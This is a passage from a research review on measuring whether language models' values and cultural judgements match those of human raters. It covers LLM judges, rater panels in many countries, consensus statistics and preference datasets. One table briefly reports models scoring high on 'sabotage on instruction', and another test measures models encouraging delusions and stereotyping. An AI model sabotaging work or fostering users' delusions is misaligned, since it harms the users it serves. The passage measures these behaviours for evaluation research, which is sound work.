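The key also assumes that a choice reflects the same values in a model as in a person. People who would ask an adult to help a friend on drugs tend to value conformity. A model may choose the same reply because its developers trained it to refer serious problems to someone qualified. It would earn points for conformity even if it encouraged users to ignore convention in everything else.

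One way to check the assumption is to see whether models that agree with one conformity reply also agree with the others. *Value Portrait* reports high consistency of this kind, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 and 0.96. This statistic approaches 1 when items rise and fall together. But the key uses only replies that correlate positively with a value, so a model that rates most replies as "like me" will look consistent on every value. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem with personality questionnaires that had few reversed items. Subtracting a model's average rating corrects its value scores, but the high alphas may still partly reflect this tendency to agree.

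A more convincing test would use the key to predict the advice that models write in answer to new questions. The predictions might fail, because models' survey answers are only weakly related to the actions they favour.

Keys also go out of date. A reply about same-sex couples might distinguish traditional people from others in one decade but barely do so in the next. The published items may also be in later models' training data. Researchers could address both problems by writing some new items every few years and asking a new group of people to rate them along with a random sample of the old ones. This would cost far less than rebuilding the whole key.

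## Language models as judges, compared with raters from five African communities

An LLM judge can score any text, including advice that a model has just written for a user, whereas a scoring key works only for the items that people rated when researchers built it. This makes the judge the closest automatic substitute for a human rater, but how well its scores match human ratings depends heavily on who the raters are.

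### From rubric to score

The prompt for a judge usually describes the task and includes the text to rate and a rubric, which is a scale that explains what each score means. It also specifies the format of the reply so that a program can extract the score.

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, used language models as judges to rate illustrated stories set in five African communities. Their prompt names the community and includes the story, its pictures, a profile of the main character and the question the story should answer. The judge must quote and categorize every passage that contains a cultural marker, such as a food or a form of address. It also checks each paragraph against its picture, then gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 1–20 means the story barely mentions the culture, 41–60 means it reflects the culture moderately, and 81–100 means it fits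 the culture closely.

A judge can score the same story differently each time, so Ochieng and colleagues ran each judge three times and averaged the results. Scores of 58, 64 and 70 would become 64. Averaging does not remove an error the judge makes in every run, such as overlooking Brazilian Portuguese in a story set in Mozambique.

Some judges compare two answers instead of scoring one, and they may favour whichever answer comes first. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore ran every comparison twice in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, with the order swapped the second time. They counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged the two results. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every pair 0.5, the same as a tie.

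### Nineteen raters and 199 stories

Ochieng and colleagues had seven language models write 199 stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes, each with four paragraphs and four pictures. The stories were about the Hausa of Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique. All were in English except the Xichangana stories, which were in Portuguese.

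The 19 raters identified with the community they rated, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. After an hour's introduction, they spent a week practising on 20 stories and then discussed their disagreements. Each then rated about 40 stories from their own community. They marked the passages and parts of pictures that influenced them, making 18,805 annotations in total, or about 25 per rater per story.

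The researchers then held 15 focus groups of about two hours each. If every rater attended all three sessions for their community, the discussions alone took about 114 hours of raters' time. All this work produced about 750 overall scores, while the five language-model judges produced nearly 3,000 without using any of the raters' time.

The focus groups explained what was wrong with the stories, which a score can't do. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa raters all objected to sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. One story treated umxhentso, a traditional AmaXhosa dance, as something to eat. A Xichangana rater pointed out that wearing a hat to a medical consultation is disrespectful, and another said that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Some stories contained no obvious mistake but could have been about anyone.

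Few of these complaints concern values in the sense of motivations that guide decisions. Moral values were one of more than 50 categories the raters could choose from, alongside clothing, transport and cooking fuel. A high score means that members of the community find a story realistic, which is only indirect evidence that they would accept the values behind its advice.

### Ranking stories and setting a pass mark

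The judges were GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. For each community, Ochieng and colleagues correlated each judge's scores with the raters' average score for each story. They also calculated how far each judge's overall average was from the raters'.

| Community | Raters | Correlation with raters (range over five judges) | Raters' average score | Judge's average minus raters' average |
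|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 65.6 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 57.4 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 76.2 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 24.5 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 62.8 | −1 to +15 |

All five judges ranked the Luo stories much as the Luo raters did. For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for the study's 25 tests. With only 40 stories, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so there could still be a modest one. But the small sample doesn't explain the difference from the Luo results, because the 95% confidence interval for the highest AmaXhosa correlation (about 0.10 to 0.63) is entirely below the interval for the lowest Luo correlation (about 0.68 to 0.90).

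The Xichangana results show why it matters that a correlation ignores constant gaps. Suppose raters give three stories 10, 25 and 40, and a judge gives them 50, 65 and 80. The correlation is perfect, although the judge scores each story 40 points higher. A developer who published every story that the judge scored at 50 or more would publish all three, even though the raters scored them all below 50.

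A small gap between a judge's average score and the raters' average can also be misleading. Adding the published gaps to the raters' averages gives each judge's own average. GPT-5.5's is between 60 and 63 for every community, while the raters' averages range from 24.5 to 76.2. GPT-5.5 therefore looks perfectly calibrated for the AmaXhosa stories, 15 points too low for the Kikuyu ones and 36 points too high for the Xichangana ones, even though its average is about the same for all of them. Ochieng and colleagues warn that some communities' raters may have been stricter than others, but GPT-5.5's scores don't reflect that either.

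The rubric's wording may also have contributed to the gaps. The top of the raters' scale describes a story that is authentic to the community, while the judges' version refers to relevance to the question, so a judge could give a story points for dealing well with diabetes. This can't be the main cause, though, because the judges also used this wording when they scored the Kikuyu stories too low.

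Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found a similar split in Nigeria. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native-speaking linguist rated how well answers suited the situation, from 0 to 2. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.883, but Gemini's average was 1.56 and the linguist's was 0.77, and the two gave the same rating only 22% of the time.

Researchers can subtract a constant gap, but they need ratings from the community to find out how large it is. Subtraction also leaves a poor ranking as it was. After the best possible straight-line adjustment, the typical error that remains is:

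remaining error = √(1 − r²) × standard deviation of the raters' scores

For a Luo judge with r = 0.89, the typical error after adjustment is 46% of the standard deviation of the raters' scores, so the adjusted scores would be useful. For a Xichangana judge with r = 0.5, it is 87%. The Xichangana raters' scores had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, so the adjusted judge would typically be off by 3.9 points. Predicting 24.5 for every story, without using a judge, would typically be off by 4.5 points, which is only slightly worse.

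### The noise ceiling

A low correlation between a judge's scores and the raters' average can result from disagreement among the raters as well as from the judge's errors. When raters disagree, their average is partly noise, so even a perfect judge could not match it exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a judge could reach given this noise.

It can be estimated from the intraclass correlation (ICC), which for a single rater is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between stories. Averaging k raters removes some of the noise:

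ICC of the average = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

noise ceiling = √(ICC of the average)

The formula takes a square root because, with a perfect judge, only the raters' scores contain noise. Among the Xichangana raters, the ICC for one person was 0.33, which is poor. For the average of four, it is 1.32 / 1.99, or 0.66, which puts the ceiling at about 0.81.

The ICCs in the next table come from Ochieng and colleagues. The ceiling and the column after it are rough calculations based on those ICCs.

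| Community | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of all raters | Noise ceiling | Expected correlation for one extra rater | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

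These ceilings are probably a little too low, because the published ICCs are the version that counts constant gaps between raters as error.

Rater noise therefore does not fully explain the results of the Xichangana judges, which reached at most 0.51 when about 0.81 was possible. It explains even less of the AmaXhosa results.

No human rater would match a perfect judge either. The "one extra rater" column estimates how well another member of the community would correlate with the existing group (the square root of the product of the two ICCs). By this estimate, the judges ranked the Luo stories better than another Luo rater would have, and the Xichangana stories about as well as another Xichangana rater. They did worse than an extra rater for the other three communities, and much worse for the AmaXhosa. The judges' main failure on the Xichangana stories was therefore the level of their scores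 rather than their ranking.

Disagreement among the raters can't explain that failure. The Xichangana raters broadly agreed that the stories were bad, and their ICC was low largely because the stories were all about equally bad. Going by the published figures, one rater's score was typically only four or five points away from a story's underlying score, while the judges' scores were off by about 40.

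### Errors that judges overlook

A judge can also reach a sensible score for the wrong reasons, so some researchers check whether it picks out the same passages as people do. They usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passages that people also marked) with recall (the share of people's passages that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

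Ochieng and colleagues compared the passages that the judges and the raters had marked as fitting the culture. F1 was 0.09 when a match required exactly the same words and category, and 0.22 when an overlap of more than half the shorter passage was enough. Agreement was low partly because the judges marked longer passages. Repeated runs of a judge agreed with each other far better (0.78) than pairs of human raters did (0.42), so a judge can be very consistent and still mark different passages from people.

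*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, creative ideas and practical advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models searched each of 1,050 answers for errors. Native speakers then checked what the others had found, and 7,470 errors remained. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of these errors (recall), and 46% of the passages it flagged were among them (precision), giving an F1 of 0.51.

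Some of those false alarms may be real errors, since an error stayed on the list only if every native speaker who checked it agreed. But an earlier Gemini model had helped find the errors, which may have made the test easier for its successor. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves.

The six best judges found 36% to 72% of plain language mistakes and 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases of missing context. One of the paper's examples of a subtler error is a story that uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Nothing in the text looks wrong without knowledge of that association. Recognizing that a story is too generic, as Ochieng's raters did, also requires knowledge of what it should have included.

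The Igbo study gives a more extreme example. Uzor and colleagues asked models to explain matters such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts. The judge and the linguist agreed closely on the quality of the language, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.833, but their kappa for cultural accuracy was 0.112. The linguist gave the explanations an average of 0.05 out of 2 for cultural accuracy, while the judge gave them 0.57.

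The kappa is low partly because the linguist gave nearly every answer a zero. The instructions also told human raters to choose the lower score when unsure, and a noise ceiling can't be estimated from only one linguist. Still, these factors can't easily account for a tenfold difference in the averages. The linguist rated only 26% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's own answers to the same questions fully correct, so the model was judging answers to questions it usually got at least partly wrong. It is also an old model, and a current one might do better.

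### Supplying the norm

These failures suggest that judges may do well when the prompt states the cultural norm and badly when they have to supply it themselves. The judges in *The Culture Within* were given the documented custom and agreed well with human annotators (κ = 0.72–0.73).

Tan and colleagues' study of Singapore also used a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, as a judge. It compared two replies written from the perspective of a group such as Chinese Buddhists. When the question was which reply better matched the group's values, the reference was the group's most common answer in the WVS. Three annotators, all Singaporeans or long-term residents, judged 100 of the same comparisons.

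| Criterion | Weighted kappa, judge and person | Weighted kappa, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the group's survey answer | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| Better reply overall | 0.568 | 0.552 |
| Sounds like a member of the group | 0.318 | 0.388 |

The judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another when it had a survey answer to check against. It did much worse at deciding which reply sounded authentic, where it had no such reference. But the raters also disagreed about authenticity, so most of the drop is probably due to the vague criterion rather than a weakness in the judge.

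The Igbo study offers indirect support. On the questions that the linguist marked, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right explanation from four options 97.2% of the time, while 26% of the explanations it wrote itself were fully correct. Recognising a norm seems much easier than producing one, though some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out. One interprets a proverb about sharing within the extended family as a call for "absolute egalitarianism".

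Two results contradict the hypothesis. The judges of the Luo and Hausa stories did well although their prompts contained no norms for either community. And in *JuICE*, answers that matched a documented norm still contained errors that native speakers had marked, because a stated norm helps a judge only with errors that the norm covers. One answer about Korean desserts said that modern bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. It passed a check against the norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but Korean annotators rejected it because no such desserts exist.

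General guidance about errors helped even less. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each type of cultural error, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and F1 barely changed (0.43 to 0.44). This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because telling a judge that smells can have unwelcome associations doesn't tell it what jasmine means in Indonesia.

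Training may help judges supply norms themselves. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, judges whose scores developers use to train other models. The reward models had to pick the best of four answers for ten cultures. The most accurate was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and values were the hardest of the four subject areas. For many of the weaker models, removing the culture's name or changing the language affected the scores more than changing the cultural content did.

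The researchers then trained a small Qwen model to write criteria for the relevant culture before choosing, and its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another method reached 75.5% with the same training data, so most of the gain probably came from the data and a smaller part from the written criteria.

Supplying a norm also changes what the judge measures. A judge given the Chinese survey answers on caring for parents might mark down advice to consider a care home, even if many of the respondents would accept that advice. Its ratings would then match the survey answers but differ from the ratings many respondents would give.

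None of these studies changes only whether the prompt states the norm. They also differ in their judges, languages, tasks and statistics, so comparing them can't show whether stating the norm matters. Researchers could test this with the stories from Mozambique by adding rules from the focus groups to the prompt, for example that people take off their hats at a medical consultation and don't speak Brazilian Portuguese, and running the same judges again. If the scores fell from the 60s towards the raters' 24.5, missing norms would explain much of the gap. The test would need new Xichangana raters, since the original ones supplied the rules.

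## Whose judgement counts: a study of raters in twelve countries

The Xichangana raters in Mozambique broadly agreed that the stories about their community were bad, so their average was a sensible reference for the LLM judges. When raters disagree, researchers must decide whose judgement an LLM judge should match. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) studied this problem with 60 raters, five each from Australia, Canada, Egypt, France, Germany, India, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States.

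The raters read short dialogues and decided whether the AI showed one of six behaviours, including political bias, implicit stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. People's values probably affect whether they see a statement as a fair generalisation or a stereotype, although the six behaviours aren't themselves values in Schwartz's sense.

### Eleven questions and 1,860 labels

The researchers chose 11 questions on which people might reasonably differ, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes a response balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote dialogues that raised these questions in each country. One Philippine dialogue involves usog, a folk explanation of illness. The AI names medical causes first but agrees to help record a visit alongside the symptoms. Raters judged whether this encouraged a delusion, answering "yes", "partially" or "no". They also saw a reason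 that Claude had written for each option.

Everyone rated 31 dialogues from their own country, which gave 372 dialogues with five labels each. The labels cost about $3,000, or $1.63 apiece.

The most common label was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. When a dialogue invoked a stereotype, raters in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines tended to say that the AI was stereotyping, while the usual label elsewhere was "partially" or "no". Ayad and colleagues write that four questions produced opposite labels in different countries. But according to the caption of their chart, eight questions had all three labels, which would mean that at least eight had both a "yes" and a "no".

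Small panels would produce some of this disagreement even if the countries had identical views. Suppose that 60% of people in every country would answer "yes" to a question and 40% "no". Each country's label for a question rests on about 15 ratings (roughly three dialogues times five raters). With 15 ratings, a country would have a "yes" majority about 79% of the time, so all 12 countries would have one only about 6% of the time.

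Raters in different countries also judged different dialogues. If Claude happened to write a more blatant stereotype for Pakistan than for Germany, the Pakistani raters would look stricter. Researchers could test this by giving some of the same dialogues to raters in every country. They could also recruit a second panel in each country to see whether its labels match those of the first.

### What a majority label leaves out

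Keeping only the majority label hides how much the raters disagreed. The panels in this table are invented. The average counts "yes" as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, as Ayad and colleagues do when they measure how strict a country is.

| Five raters' answers | Majority label | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| 3 yes, 2 no | Yes | 0.6 |
| 5 partially | Partially | 0.5 |
| 2 yes, 1 partially, 2 no | None | 0.5 |

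On the dialogue with three "yes" answers and two "no" answers, a judge's "yes" counts as fully correct even though two raters disagree, while a "no" counts as just as wrong as it would if all five raters had answered "yes". If the same two people are outvoted every time, perhaps because they belong to a religious minority, the labels will never reflect their views.

Keeping the full spread of answers would help, but five people are too few to measure it well. If three out of five say "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who would agree runs from about 15% to 95%.

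The raters in *CuBEs* often disagreed. Weighted kappa between raters from the same country was 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.52 in Egypt, but only 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. The overall figure was 0.28.

Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with the majority labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and was much cheaper. These figures can't be compared directly with the agreement of 0.28 between raters, because the majority label of five people is less noisy than one person's label. A fairer test would leave out one rater at a time and compare both that rater and the judge with the other four.

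All four candidate judges agreed with people most in the countries where people agreed with each other, as expected from the noise ceiling. A poor result in France may therefore reflect disagreement in the French labels more than a flaw in the judge.

Claude's double role as author and candidate judge is another weakness. Unsure raters may have followed the reasons Claude supplied, which would make their labels more like a language model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't seem to have gained much from this, since Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the raters more than it did. But a shared way of reasoning could have raised all four judges' agreement with the raters.

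### A score that fell from 8.78 to 2.72

Ayad and colleagues then tested 13 models for all six behaviours, with and without a country in the scenario. For each setting they ran nine conversations, three each about work, health and family. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the user and scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

| Model and behaviour | No culture named | Average over 12 countries | 95% interval for the change |
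|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, political bias | 8.78 | 2.72 | −6.78 to −5.32 |
| Kimi K2, sabotage on instruction | 4.67 | 8.31 | +0.98 to +6.22 |
| GPT-4o, stereotyping | 2.89 | 5.45 | +0.49 to +4.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, political bias | 2.56 | 2.45 | −1.91 to +1.37 |
| GPT-5.4, political bias | 3.89 | 3.91 | −2.41 to +2.22 |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance, but it is also the most extreme result in the study. Of the 78 combinations of model and behaviour, 14 have an interval that excludes zero, compared with about four expected by chance.

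When the scenario named no country, the political tests mostly drew on the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while tests set in non-Western countries drew on religion and colonial history. Claude may be more even-handed on those subjects. The scenarios may also have put less pressure on it to take sides, or Gemini may be better at detecting American bias than Egyptian bias. The study can't separate these explanations because its human raters labelled other dialogues. Asking Egyptians to score the Egyptian conversations, where Claude averaged 1.2, would be a good way to test them.

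All the dialogues and conversations were in English, a minority language in several of the 12 countries, so the results may not hold for people who use these models in Arabic, Hindi or French. Raters only had to be "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with the country they represented.

### Scoring a judge against each group separately

One response to disagreement is to keep groups of raters separate. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese raters score 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture from 1 to 5. The paper's example of a cultural difference is convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals.

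Raters agreed with others in their own group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese raters. But the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about how good or appropriate things were rather than what they were looking at.

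The low correlation shows what can go wrong with a combined reference. If the Americans rate a meal 1 and the Chinese raters rate it 5, the average is 3, and a judge that gives it a 3 will look perfect even though it is two points away from both groups. The correlation doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the researchers chose many of the items to divide them.

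On Chinese images, the six judges in the study had an average error of 1.83 points against the American raters and 0.94 against the Chinese raters. On American images, the errors were 0.87 against the American raters and 1.10 against the Chinese raters. The judges' apparent lean towards the Chinese raters comes partly from generous scoring. They rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so they tended to match whichever group liked an item more, and on these Chinese images that was usually the Chinese raters.

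Prompts did little to correct it. When the researchers told the judges to answer as an American, five of the six still gave the Chinese images ratings closer to those of the Chinese raters than to those of the Americans. When the judges were first shown five rated examples, their ratings matched the American raters' slightly less well, even if Americans had rated the examples.

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. This takes little effort and is less misleading than a single number, but it only works if each group has something like a common view. The raters in their study were all aged 24 to 30, were fluent in both cultures, and judged pictures. In *CuBEs*, a separate score for France would compare the judge with five people who hardly agreed with one another. Dividing the French raters further, by religion or age, would leave one or two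 people in each group.

### Testing whether a group shares an answer key

Researchers can use cultural consensus theory to check whether a group shares a view before using that view as a reference. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed the theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who don't know the right answers to their questions or which of their informants are well informed. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the test-takers' answers.

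The theory assumes that two people agree only because both know some of the same answers. Notes from Lehigh University give the central formula:

r_ij ≈ D_i × D_j

Here r_ij is the correlation between the answers of persons i and j, and D is each person's correlation with the unknown key. Suppose three people's answers correlate with the key at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their answers should then correlate with one another at 0.72 (first and second), 0.45 (first and third) and 0.40 (second and third). Researchers see only these three correlations, but they can use them to calculate the first person's D, which is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9.

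Researchers then estimate the key as an average that gives more weight to people with a higher D. If the three people answer a question with 2, 2 and 4, the plain average is 2.67 and the weighted average is (0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) / 2.2, or 2.45.

All of this assumes that the group has only one key. To check, researchers put all the correlations in a table and calculate its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement a single shared pattern can explain, and the next measures how much a second, unrelated pattern adds. If four people all correlate with one another at 0.6, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 7. If they form two pairs that correlate at 0.6 within each pair and at zero across pairs, the two largest are both 1.6, a ratio of 1. By convention, a ratio of at least 3 indicates a single key.

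This cutoff is only a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.62, 2.76 and 3.32 for three groups who answered questions about state capitals. Those questions have one correct set of answers, so a low ratio can reflect a lack of knowledge rather than different views.

A high ratio can also mislead. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), one model played four people from each of 20 countries. Every country passed easily, with a median ratio above 22, but because the same model gave all the answers, passing shows very little about whether real people in those countries agree.

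### Consensus in ten countries

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to WVS answers from ten countries on 12 topics. Five have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five have more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). Ten models answered 146 of the survey's questions in the role of someone from each country, using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

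The researchers estimated one key from people's answers and another from the models' answers, and they report how often the two keys matched after rounding. They also compare the share of agreement that a single pattern explains. This share is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the example of four people who all agree, it is 2.8 / 4, or 0.70.

| Topic | Keys match, less diverse countries | Keys match, more diverse countries | Models' share minus people's, less diverse | Models' share minus people's, more diverse |
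|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave people's consensus answer but agreed with one another more than people do. On science and economics, they also agreed with one another, but their answers often differed from people's. A developer who looked only at how consistent the models were would miss that difference.

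Some of these results have simpler explanations. The models' 60 sets of answers come from only ten models, which partly explains their extra agreement. The keys are also easier to match on corruption, where the scale has four points, than on science, where it has ten. The sample questions for "happiness and well-being" ask whether the family has gone without food, medicine or shelter. Most people in a rich country will answer "never", so their agreement reflects their circumstances rather than their values.

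The correlations may also be very noisy. Pothugunta and Lalor accepted groups of as few as four questions, while the Lehigh University notes quote advice to use at least 20. With five questions, the answers of two people who respond at random will typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative. The paper also doesn't report which countries pass the three-to-one check, so researchers can't use it to find out where a single national key would be a fair reference.

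Using the theory for values raises a deeper problem. Romney and colleagues call a person's D "cultural competence", which makes sense for knowledge of the medicinal uses of plants. But a German who rejects the duty to care for parents still knows the German answer, and giving that person less weight would make the majority look larger than it is. The theory seems more useful for deciding whether to use a single reference at all. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) describe versions that can detect several answer keys within one group, which suits divided populations better.

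The labels from *CuBEs* would be good for this test, since each rater judged 31 dialogues. Nigeria might well pass and France fail, but with five raters per country the result would need repeating.

### Settled questions and open ones

Both approaches look for the answer that a group prefers. The third approach, which Chen and colleagues used for their question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages, instead sets requirements for a good answer. If annotators decide that law, science or ethics has settled an issue, the answer must hold to the accepted position and not excuse violations of it. If they decide it is open, the answer must respect local law and feeling, include the main perspectives and avoid pushing one side.

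This suits the care-home question well, because Germans who disagree about the duty might still agree on whether an answer treats both views fairly.

Model judges often fail to make the distinction. One question in Urdu asks whether the system would improve if women were removed from jobs. The annotators accepted an answer that rejected the idea, but Claude Opus 4.6 marked it down for leaving out conservative religious arguments. GPT-5.4 similarly required balance on reproductive rights in Spain, an issue the annotators considered settled.

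Detailed criteria made the model judges more accurate overall but sometimes much too strict. Ten leading models agreed with the annotators on 69% to 76% of the answers when given only a definition of appropriate values, and on 74% to 83% when given the full checklist. But with the checklist, GPT-5.2 passed only 37% of the answers that the annotators had accepted, because an answer that failed any one item failed overall.

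The weak point is who decides that an issue is settled. Spanish law protects reproductive rights, but some Spaniards oppose abortion, and an answer can ignore them if the issue is called settled. In Chen and colleagues' study, two native speakers of each language labelled every item and a third resolved their differences. When the labels could not be reconciled, the researchers replaced the item. The dataset therefore leaves out some of the cases where people disagree most and a judge most needs guidance.

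The three approaches work better together. Researchers could first check whether German raters share a view. If they do, it makes sense to score the judge against that view and report the German result separately from the Chinese one. If they don't, the researchers could ask the same raters whether an answer is fair to people who disagree with them.

### Larger collections of preferences

Larger studies avoid some of the problems of five-person panels. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. In late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models about subjects they chose, many controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants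 rated every reply on a sliding scale.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They also released Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

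| Collection | People | Countries | What they judged | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CuBEs* | 60 | 12 | Dialogues written for their country | 5 |
| *Jury Duty* | 10 | 2 | The same images in both countries | 5 per country |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | Replies to their own messages | 1 |
| Survey for Community Alignment | 15,000 | 5 | Four replies to each of 20 prompts | About 5,000 |
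| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | Four replies to set prompts and their own | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

A larger sample doesn't remove disagreement. In PRISM, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Even the model that Americans chose most often would win only 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

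PRISM also shows how the choice of raters can hurt a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a panel of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. When the panel was all white, the population as a whole seemed slightly more satisfied than with a representative panel, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have picked the all-white panel.

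Nearly every PRISM participant wrote different messages, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagree about values or asked about different things. The small panels avoid this problem.

### Does preferring a reply mean that it fits one's values?

Participants can only choose from the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four replies are secular, a religious participant's choice won't show whether they would have preferred a reply that draws on their faith.

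When the researchers drew four replies at a time from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four replies representing diverse values. Community Alignment uses this second method for most of its replies.

For the survey, the researchers edited the replies by hand. Each prompt had four replies: one at each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and a default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. People's choices varied widely within every country, while all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in English. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

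That figure could make people look further from the models than they are, because the main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the default reply. The scores are also averages, so someone who always picks the balanced reply gets the same score as someone who picks the traditional reply half the time and the secular one the other half.

Even with a good range of replies, people may choose for reasons other than values. On average, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, but rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54, with answers spread across the scale. They also gave lower scores to refusals and slightly higher scores to longer replies. Yao and colleagues' participants likewise seldom gave values as their reason.

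A preference is therefore better evidence about values when the replies differ mainly in the values they express. The survey's hand-edited replies come closer to this than PRISM's, which came from models of very different quality. Asking people why they chose a reply also helps, and Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons.

### Are human ratings the right standard?

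There is a strong case that the members of a culture are the people to ask whether a model's values suit them. An automatic probe that called an answer suitable for Nigerians when most Nigerians rejected it would be wrong. Kirk and colleagues also argue, on grounds of justice, that people affected by a technology should have a say in it, and that local people know things about their communities that developers don't. Without their input, the developers' own values are likely to become the default.

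But people can prefer things that are bad for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want models to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm, and others who want models to take their side in political arguments. A majority may also approve of advice that treats a minority badly. On this view, ratings are evidence to weigh against people's interests and rights when deciding what a model should do.

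Human ratings also contain measurement error. They depend on the replies shown, the wording of the question and the time people have to think. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach a different view when they discuss an issue as a group than when they answer alone. Most raters are crowdworkers, who may differ from other people in their country. In *CuBEs*, raters also saw a language model's reasons for each answer.

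Both cases can be right, because people's considered judgement is different from the labels a study collects. Their judgement is the best available standard for whether an answer suits them, although it doesn't settle whether the answer is ethical. The labels only estimate that judgement, and researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is. A judge that disagrees with the French majority in *CuBEs* may be mistaken, but another five French raters might well disagree with it too.
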